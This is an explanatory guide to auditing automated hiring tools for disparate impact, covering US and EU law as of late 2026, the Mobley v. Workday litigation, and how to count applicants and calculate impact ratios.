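# Auditing automated hiring tools for disparate impact, and what audits miss when applicants adapt

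## Hiring tools, disparate impact and the purpose of an audit

A disparate impact audit of a hiring tool checks whether software that sorts job applicants passes people of some races or genders less often than others, and whether the demands of the job justify the difference. Such software is usually called an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). It scores, ranks or recommends applicants, and so replaces or strongly shapes a human decision. The legal idea behind the audit comes from American civil rights law of the 1960s and 1970s, when employers sorted applicants with diploma requirements and paper tests. Auditors still use the measures that federal agencies devised for those requirements and tests.

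### Software along the hiring process

Employers now use software at every stage of hiring. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), which builds on an inventory in *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), describes tools for everything from writing the job posting to predicting whether a candidate will accept a given salary.

| Stage | What the employer does | Typical software |
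|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Describes the vacancy and puts it in front of people | Language models that draft postings; ad delivery and job recommendation systems |
| Application | Collects résumés and answers | Applicant tracking systems, résumé parsers, chatbots |
| Screening | Cuts the pool to a manageable size | Qualifying questions, résumé scorers, language models that rate résumés |
| Assessment | Tests the people who remain | Games, coding tests, personality questionnaires |
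| Interview | Questions candidates, live or on video | Automated scoring of recorded answers |
| Offer | Picks someone and sets the terms | Background checks, models that predict acceptance |

Much of this software falls outside the definition of an AEDT. A program that books interview slots, for example, does not rank candidates. A résumé scorer extracts skills, job titles and dates from each résumé and ranks candidates by how closely these match the job description. An employer can also give the résumé and job description to a large language model and ask for a rating. In an automated interview, the candidate records answers to fixed questions, and a model infers personality or "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice.

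*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications that passed through the models of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, about 42% of applications are not recommended, and with some 2,400 applications per position, a hiring manager is unlikely to look at them.

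Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary enormously with the question asked. In the most useful recent survey, *The State of AI in HR 2026* from SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting. Some 39% used it somewhere in human resources, and among organizations with at least 5,000 employees the share was 60%. SHRM surveyed its own research panel in December 2025, did not weight the answers, and gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so the 27% is approximate. The share of applications that go through such software is probably higher than the share of organizations that use it, because large employers adopt AI more often and presumably receive more applications.

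Other estimates are much higher. The common claim that over 90% of employers use hiring algorithms comes from *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, which surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. That figure covers any recruiting system that filters or ranks candidates, including one that only excludes people with a gap in their employment history. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 poll by the résumé company Resume Genius, in which nearly 80% of hiring managers said they used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 6% said that it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Auditors should still consider the wider category, because a fixed rule can shut out one group as effectively as a trained model can. The founding case in disparate impact law concerned such a rule.

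### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute against discrimination at work, covers two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, and the plaintiff has to prove that motive. Under disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful, whatever the employer's motive, if it harms one group more than others and the job does not justify it.

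Both disparate treatment and disparate impact occurred at Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company practiced disparate treatment by openly confining Black employees to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments reserved for whites. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking any job outside that department. These requirements applied to everyone, but their impact was unequal. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, where the same two tests were part of a battery, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

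In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), thirteen Black employees challenged the company's diploma and test requirements. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the company might not have intended to discriminate, but ruled against it because Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation." The company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work. A vice-president testified only that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions.

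*Griggs* put the burden of justification on the employer. How heavy that burden should be remained in dispute for the next twenty years: Spiropoulos, in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, describes courts that at first demanded a great deal of employers and later moved away from that position. Congress settled the structure, if not every detail, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The order of proof, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sets it out, is this:

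1. The plaintiff proves, generally with statistics, that a particular practice has a substantial adverse impact on a protected group. The employer can criticize the statistics or offer its own.
2. The employer then has to prove that the practice is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This is another selection method that serves the employer's need about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

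The same test applies to the cutoff score an employer sets as well as to the scoring method. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in a case against Philadelphia's transit authority, for instance, concerned a cutoff score with a disparate impact on women. The choice of 0.5 as the passing score for an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) can therefore be challenged separately from the model that produces the scores.

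An audit that only compares pass rates therefore addresses just the first step of a plaintiff's case. A large gap does not establish a violation, since the employer may have good evidence that the tool predicts job performance. An auditor who wants to advise on legality also has to examine that evidence and look for less discriminatory alternatives.

### Measuring the gap

Lawyers and auditors call the measured gap adverse impact: one group passes a selection step at a substantially lower rate than another. Two quantities describe it. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who pass a step divided by the number who were assessed at it. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group that passes most often. For example:

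- A tool assesses 200 men and passes 100, a selection rate of 100/200 = 0.50.
- It assesses 150 women and passes 54, a selection rate of 54/150 = 0.36, so the women's impact ratio is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72.

The women's impact ratio of 0.72 in the example is low enough to matter under the convention set by the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under its four-fifths rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The legal standing of the Guidelines is now uncertain because the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Audits still commonly use the impact ratio.

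The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the Guidelines (EEOC, 2024) allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. Adverse impact may not be present when the ratio is below 0.8 if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance, or if a special recruiting program has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

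### Why deleting race and gender leaves the gap

A common defense of an automated tool is that it never receives an applicant's race or gender. This rules out one crude form of disparate treatment. It does little about disparate impact, and a line of arithmetic shows why. Write *f(x)* for the tool's decision on an applicant with characteristics *x*, equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. The selection rate of group *g* is then

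*s(g)* = Σ *P(x | g)* · *f(x)*,

the sum, over all possible sets of characteristics, of how common each set is in the group times the decision that follows from it. Group membership appears nowhere in *f*. It still affects the result through *P(x | g)*, because the characteristics are more common in some groups than in others. Duke Power's diploma rule is the simplest case: *f* is 1 for anyone with a diploma, and on the census figures the two selection rates would have been 0.34 and 0.12.

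The problem grows with richer data, because many inputs are proxies, characteristics that correlate with a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it. Fabris and colleagues note that names and spoken languages on a résumé can indicate a migration background, and that voice and appearance in a video can indicate gender. The languages can still indicate a migration background after an employer deletes the name. A model trained on an employer's past decisions can also learn the preferences that shaped them. If earlier managers rated women lower for the same work, a model built to predict those ratings can do so more accurately by using any information that indicates gender.

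A characteristic that is more common in one group can be a real job requirement rather than a proxy for group membership. For example, a nursing license may be more common among women, but nurses need one to work. The formula cannot distinguish a requirement from a proxy, which is why the legal test also considers whether the characteristic is relevant to the job.

Game-based hiring tools can also have adverse impact, even though the way someone plays reveals nothing obvious about race. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions for which they had enough data, after a statistical correction for testing so many positions at once. This happened even though pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from each model before clients use it. This is strong evidence that neither leaving out demographic data nor correcting a model in advance guarantees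 equal pass rates among real applicants. Somebody therefore has to collect race and gender data for the audit, even if the tool never uses it.

### Who does the auditing

What an audit can establish depends on who carries it out, because auditors differ in the records they can obtain.

An auditor hired by the employer or the vendor can inspect the model, its training data and its scores, which most outsiders cannot, but the client decides what to hand over and how far the inquiry goes. In one audit that pymetrics funded, external researchers examined seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That audit answered its narrow question fairly, but an inspection of this kind does not show what happens to applicants after deployment, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and their data show gaps that it could not have revealed. A vendor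 may also not know whom its clients hired, and an employer cannot tell whether the applicants it rejected were also rejected by the same tool elsewhere.

Outside researchers are independent but usually have much less access. Their standard method is the matched-application test, in which they submit the same application with only the signals of race or gender changed. In the largest such study before 2026, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They could see which applications drew a reply, but not whether software or a recruiter had made the decision. In the pymetrics study, a rare exception, a vendor opened its records under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. Even there, the data included the tool's recommendations but not the employers' decisions, and only 40% of applicants had stated their race.

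Regulators and litigants can compel disclosure. The Guidelines tell employers to keep records of impact by race and sex and have them available for inspection. If an employer has kept no such records and employs unusually few members of a group, the EEOC and other agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. Through litigation, plaintiffs can also obtain evidence of how employees perform after hiring. The plaintiffs in *Griggs* won partly because the record showed how people without diplomas had performed at the plant. But a lawsuit generally begins after the employer has rejected people, and it concerns only one defendant's practices.

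### The people outside the count

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court assessed whom Duke Power's diploma requirement would exclude by citing census figures for all men in North Carolina, whether or not they had applied to the company. Most audits of automated employment decision tools (AEDTs) start from a smaller group, the people the tool scored. Applicants' choices affect who is in that group and can change the impact ratio in misleading ways.

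The tool from the earlier example passes 100 of 200 men and 54 of 150 women. If 42 of the women it would have rejected learn how the employer screens and decide not to apply, the tool passes 54 of 108 women. Their selection rate rises from 0.36 to 0.50 and their impact ratio from 0.72 to 1.00, although the number of women who pass is the same.

Staying away is only one form of adaptation, which means anything applicants do in response to how they expect to be screened. Fuller and colleagues describe job seekers who give up looking for work after repeated rejections. Others rewrite their applications. In the CPA Practice Advisor report, a career expert at Resume Genius urges job seekers to make their keywords easy to spot so that they get past the first filter. Still others change their route to a decision-maker, for instance by finding an employee to refer them, and may never receive a score.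 People have unequal access to information, writing help and well-placed friends, so there is no reason to expect these responses to be spread evenly across groups.

A tool-only audit examines just the tool's outputs for the people it assessed. A whole-process audit follows applicants from first contact to offer, by every route, including those that bypass the tool. The Guidelines lean toward the broader view because they direct attention first to the total selection process for a job and then, if that shows adverse impact, to its components. In practice the tool's log is the easiest thing to audit, but it covers only people who chose to apply through a route that used the tool, and it records the applications they thought would pass.

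## Which laws call for an audit at the end of 2026

Very few laws require employers to audit hiring tools. The main American example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) and a public summary of the results. Elsewhere, employers audit mostly because rejected applicants can sue them, and an audit shows their legal risk while they can still change the tool. The federal government largely withdrew from disparate impact cases during 2025 and 2026, but private plaintiffs and several states continued to pursue them.

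| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Does it require an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (race, sex, religion, national origin) | In force; federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact, but private suits continue | No |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | In force; basis of the age claims against Workday | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yes, every year |
| California civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | No, but testing counts as evidence |
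| Colorado's AI statute | Rewritten in 2026; new version due to start January 1, 2027 | No; the 2024 version would have required impact assessments |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | In force since January 2026 | No, but a separate law requires some employers to report race data |
| New Jersey disparate impact rules | In force since December 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for hiring systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 | Partly: vendors must examine their data for bias and assess the system |

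### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, but it can direct the agencies that enforce it. The EEOC soon followed with an internal memo saying it planned to drop nearly every open charge based on disparate impact alone by the end of September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's client note.

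Applicants must still file a charge with the EEOC before they can sue under Title VII. In the past, the agency might have investigated, demanded the employer's records and pressed for a settlement. Crowell & Moring now expects it to issue a right-to-sue letter immediately, which lets the applicant go to court without an investigation. The applicant's own lawyers must then obtain the hiring data and pay an expert to analyze it. That probably discourages small cases more than large class actions, where many claimants share the cost.

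The Department of Labor has abolished rules that came close to a federal audit duty. Issued under a 1965 executive order, they required federal contractors to analyze their personnel decisions for selection disparities, as Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* explains. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and most contractors had dropped their programs before the department formally rescinded the rules, effective October 26, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

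### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The legal argument for the retreat came from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked it whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the agency interprets them. Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser answered no in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9.

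Gaiser argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government, not equal outcomes. His main concern is how employers respond when they find a gap between groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because New Haven had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit. Gaiser argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers will use race to manage their numbers if a gap alone creates legal risk. In his view, the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that it could not practice itself.

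Rather than declare the statute void, Gaiser reads it narrowly, as a way of detecting hidden intent. He relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. For Title VII, he derives three requirements:

1. **A lower bar for business necessity.** The employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job. Only arbitrary or irrational practices with no plausible connection to it can create liability.
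2. **Robust causation.** From the complaint onward, the plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the gap, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
3. **An equally effective alternative.** The plaintiff must prove that another available practice would produce a smaller gap and serve the employer just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails.

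Gaiser also rejects the Uniform Guidelines' requirement of validation, meaning research to show that a selection procedure measures or predicts something needed for the job. He counts 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, and considers this far more than Title VII requires.

*Griggs* is the hardest case for Gaiser's reading, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Gaiser replies that those findings were doubtful, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Supreme Court accepted the findings and still ruled against the company. Gaiser's presumption would now favor the kind of diploma and test requirements that the Court struck down.

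Congress's response to *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) raises another difficulty. In that case, the Supreme Court left the plaintiff with the burden of persuading the court that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed this in 1991 by requiring the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it stated that it meant to restore the concepts in *Griggs*. If an employer can meet that standard with anything "rational, convenient, or helpful," little of the burden remains. Gaiser answers that in law "necessary" often means merely useful, and that the Supreme Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability for statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. But the Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in that same case.

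The dispute over alternatives is a closer call. In the 1991 law, Congress told courts to apply the concept of an alternative as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Gaiser cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective. Although Congress set that case aside, the passage he cites repeats a 1988 Supreme Court plurality opinion, so his position has some support in the earlier law.

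Gaiser's argument about causation is stronger, because plaintiffs already have to identify a specific practice. But Title VII makes an exception when the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, in which case a court may treat the whole process as one practice. A plaintiff could invoke this exception against a model that combines hundreds of inputs into a single score.

Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends disparate impact law on more practical grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the law tests whether any screening device measures what the job requires, and that it protects qualified workers of all backgrounds. She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Searching for hidden intent is poorly suited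 to that problem, because a résumé scorer has no motive and the manager who bought it may sincerely have believed it was fair.

Federal agencies treat the Office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. Crowell & Moring advises clients that employers can still lose a disparate impact case under existing case law, and that defendants will now use Gaiser's arguments. Some judges may accept them, particularly since the Supreme Court expressly left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*. An auditor should therefore judge the tool by existing case law, but also keep evidence of what the tool itself contributed to the gap and what any alternative would cost, which would matter under the stricter view too. *Ricci* also shows that employers need to be careful how they respond to an audit. Title VII forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex,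 even to close a gap.

### The Uniform Guidelines and workforce reports

The EEOC's withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines was still under review in the government's latest listing, from late October 2026, and news coverage since then reports no final rule. The four agencies that adopted the Guidelines are rescinding them separately. The Department of Labor's rescission removed its only regulations that contained them, according to HR Daily Advisor. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring, removed the references from its own rules on July 31 and called the Guidelines unlawful in its announcement. The EEOC and the Justice Department each sent a rescission to the White House on October 16, and *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's public list of rules under review, showed both as pending several days later.

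National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC had planned to issue its final rule in November and put it into effect in January 2027. Those dates were targets, and they applied only to the interpretive part of the Guidelines, which covers how employers should measure adverse impact and validate a procedure. The agency planned a separate proposal to end the recordkeeping requirements, and that proposal must go through public comment. Until it is final, employers must still keep the required records.

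Even a complete rescission of the Guidelines would leave disparate impact liability in place, because the claim and the employer's defense are both in the statute. Employers would lose an officially approved method of proving that defense. According to National Law Review, courts may continue to find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive, and it advises employers to keep their validation records. The four-fifths rule would lose its official source, but auditors and courts could still use it.

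The EEOC's plan to stop collecting workforce demographics is at an earlier stage. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many workers of each sex, race and ethnicity they employ in ten broad job categories. The threshold for federal contractors has been 50 employees. The commission voted 2–1 on July 21, 2026, to propose ending these reports, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The commission argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and not worth the burden on employers, which it had earlier estimated at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year.

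In its notice, the EEOC (2026) set a public hearing for August 11 and a comment deadline of August 24. No final rule appeared on the October list, so the reporting requirement formally remained in effect. Repealing it would do limited damage to audits of hiring tools, because the reports count employees rather than applicants and can't be used to calculate selection rates. They are useful for spotting employers whose workforce looks unusual for their industry.

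### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of liability for hiring software is a private lawsuit against Workday, which sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organizations. Many of them use it to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithms discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He had applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

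Workday was never Mobley's prospective employer, so his lawyers needed another legal basis for suing it. Title VII and the other federal employment statutes define an employer to include its agents. Mobley argues that employers delegated part of their traditional hiring role to Workday by letting its software recommend some applicants and reject others. The EEOC supported this theory in a 2024 brief, before the change of administration. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the theory to proceed because the complaint described software that took part in the decision rather than mechanically applying an employer's criteria. She rejected the alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. Lin decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. No court has yet found that Workday acted as an agent or that its tools discriminated.

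In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. People with similar claims have to opt in to a collective action, whereas members of a class action are usually included unless they opt out. The certification let the plaintiffs notify older applicants, and more than 15,000 joined.

In June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims under California law survived because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. That reasoning could matter to applicants outside California, since many large software vendors are based there.

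The case is now about whether thousands of applicants can sue together. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the two filings, sets out the company's main arguments:

- The three challenged features came from two companies and learned from different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
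- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the agency question job by job.
- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined the age collective, no evidence shows that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data that Workday and others produced contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

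Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A more useful comparison would be of success rates, by age, with the features on and off. The missing data are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, but a good audit can prevent such gaps by recording which features were active for each vacancy, who received a score and what happened next.

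Lin has set a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still bring individual suits, though few rejected applicants could afford the experts. The June opinion does not directly threaten the age claim, because Gaiser expressly did not address age discrimination. But an employer can defend itself against an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that the age statute allows employees, but not applicants, to bring disparate impact claims, though those rulings do not bind a court in California.

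### State rules

Federal agencies cannot withdraw state laws, so those laws give employers a separate reason to audit. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not repeal any of them.

California's Civil Rights Council has gone furthest in rewarding audits without requiring them. Its regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. A court weighing a claim or defense can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. The regulations also define an employer's agents broadly enough to cover a vendor that screens applicants for the employer, much as Mobley argues under federal law.

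National Law Review recommends that employers analyze their data through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege protects the results from disclosure. But an employer that wants credit for its testing will generally have to disclose it. Employers should decide before an audit starts whether it will be confidential legal advice or evidence for later use, because the choice affects who commissions the audit and what the auditor writes down.

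California's privacy agency has also added rules for larger businesses. From January 1, 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make hiring decisions will have to notify applicants and, in some cases, let them opt out. It won't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to use this exception has good reason to test the tool first.

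Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. The amendment does not require an audit. An older Illinois law on video interviews comes closer to requiring one. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and do not advance, and a state agency then checks the reports for racial bias. Very few employers have to report, because a single human review exempts them from the requirement.

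New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover automated hiring tools along with other employment practices. They don't require routine audits, but they give applicants a claim that does not depend on how the federal government interprets Title VII.

Colorado's new AI statute is due to start on January 1, 2027, and relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance for human review. In May 2026 it replaced a 2024 statute that had seemed likely to impose the broadest duties in the country, and whose start the legislature had already postponed from February to June 30, 2026. The earlier statute would have required employers that use high-risk AI in hiring to run a risk management program and complete yearly impact assessments, with an exemption for some small employers.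 The law has changed often, so employers with Colorado applicants should check the current text before planning an audit around it.

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has instead barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to the trade site report *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act applies to vendors and employers outside the Union if they use the software's output inside it, so it can cover an American company that screens applicants for a job in Dublin.

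Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document the system and make human oversight possible. Before selling a hiring system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, but can do so without an outside auditor. The Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and does not require anyone to publish selection rates.

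The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also inform workers' representatives and the applicants concerned about the system. Public bodies and some private providers of public services must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but most private employers need not. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, also takes on the provider's duties.

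These obligations were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date for hiring systems to December 2, 2027. Employers should check this date against the published amendment. The delay does not affect the Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which has applied since February 2025. The Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment, so a tool that scores a candidate's enthusiasm from facial expressions or tone of voice may already be illegal in the EU, regardless of its impact ratio. European law on indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, also remains in force.

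## Collecting applicant data and calculating impact ratios

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the number of people the tool assessed in each of two groups and the number in each group who passed. Most of the work and most of the room for error are in deciding whom to count and finding out which group each person belongs to.

### Who counts as an applicant

The EEOC has never settled who counts as an applicant for a job advertised online. In 1979 the agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines described an applicant as someone who "has indicated an interest in being considered" for a job (FindLaw, *Defining an “Applicant” in the High Tech World*, 2004). That definition was workable for paper forms, but online it might cover everyone who has posted a résumé on a job site. In 2004 the EEOC and three other agencies proposed a narrower definition, under which the employer had to be filling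 a particular position and the person had to have shown interest in that position and followed the employer's standard application procedure. The EEOC (2008) dropped the proposal after public comment and did not replace it.

The 2004 conditions are still a sensible starting point for an audit, because an employer can check them against its own records. Counting only people who also meet the minimum qualifications is riskier. If Duke Power had counted only men with diplomas as applicants, its diploma rule would have appeared to reject nobody. The modern equivalent of that rule is a qualifying question that removes people before the tool scores their résumés, so an audit should treat the question as a separate step with its own selection rates.

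The auditor should write down rules for awkward cases before seeing any results. These would do for a résumé scorer:

| What happened | How to count the person |
|---|---|
| Began the application but never submitted it | Not assessed; report the number separately |
| Failed a qualifying question | Assessed and rejected at the question, not assessed by the scorer |
| Received a score, then withdrew | Assessed by the scorer, with the result it gave |
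| Received a score, but the employer filled the job before reading the application | The same, with a note that no one read it |
| Applied twice for the same vacancy | Once, using the application the employer considered |
| Came through a referral and skipped the scorer | Not assessed by the scorer; keep the record and note the route |

Auditors should examine unfinished applications separately, because the tool's selection rates will not show, for example, whether women abandon a 40-minute assessment more often than men.

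In a Federal Register notice, the government estimated that recordkeeping under the Guidelines takes 887,869 employers about 15.4 million hours a year, or about 17 hours each. It argued that accurate data on the flow of applicants help employers find weaknesses in their recruitment and selection. The Guidelines let an employer with many applicants keep the information for only a sample of them, if the sample is large enough and representative.

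### What counts as passing

If a tool simply accepts or rejects applicants, its log already contains the result. Many tools produce a score or a ranking instead, so the auditor has to find out how the employer used it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that some employers interview everyone above a threshold, while others interview people in order of rank until they make an offer. Others give the score to a recruiter, who weighs it with other information about the applicant. If recruiters opened only the top 50 of 400 ranked résumés, those 50 applicants passed, regardless of any passing score in the vendor's manual.

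A tool can have more than two results. Bommasani and colleagues note that some pymetrics clients split "recommend" into "recommend" and "highly recommend," or sort applicants into five tiers. If recruiters call only applicants in the top tier, an audit of the basic recommendation doesn't measure who gets called. The auditor can calculate a selection rate for each tier, counting everyone who reaches that tier or a higher one.

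When there is no cutoff, or different clients use different ones, auditors often fall back on the scoring rate. This is the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone the tool scored:

scoring rate of group *g* = (members of *g* who score above the overall median) / (members of *g* who received a score).

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. New York City's audits use this measure for tools that give scores. It is convenient for vendors because it needs no information from employers, but using it amounts to assuming that the tool passes the top half of applicants. Coarse scores can also distort the ratio. If a language model rates résumés from 1 to 10 and gives most of them a 7, the median is 7, and only the minority rated 8 or higher count as scoring above it.

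Tools that summarize candidates and parsers that list their skills have no pass rate. As Raghavan and Kim observe, tests that compare selection rates do not suit such systems. The auditor can still compare recruiters' decisions across groups, but that comparison alone won't separate the effect of the summary from the recruiter's own judgment.

### The period and the source of the records

A longer period gives more data, and the EEOC's Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. But vendors retrain models and employers change cutoffs, so a two-year total may combine results from three different tools. An auditor should record the model version and cutoff behind each decision, calculate results for each version, and combine them only if the rates look similar. The period should also end early enough for the employer to have dealt with most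 of the applications in it, because pending applications will look like rejections.

A long period also includes some people more than once. The pymetrics system, for example, reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who applies for five jobs in that time contributes five results from one performance. The usual significance tests assume independent observations, so counting each application as a separate person makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

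A new tool may have no records of use, so the vendor may instead offer test data, which are résumés or game results from another source, run through the model. In the formula given earlier, the selection rate depends on *f(x)*, the tool's decision, and on *P(x | g)*, how common each set of characteristics is in the group. Test data use the right *f*, but their *P(x | g)* comes from a different pool of people. For example, a test on recent graduates won't show how a tool treats older applicants with long gaps in their work history. Test data are useful for catching a bad model before launch, but auditors should replace them with real records as soon as they can.

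### Asking applicants for their race and gender

Applicants are the best source of their own demographic data. The employer should ask everyone the same voluntary questions when they apply, before the tool scores them, and keep the answers away from both the tool and the recruiters. An employer that asks only new hires has no demographic data on the applicants it rejected, so it cannot calculate a selection rate for each group.

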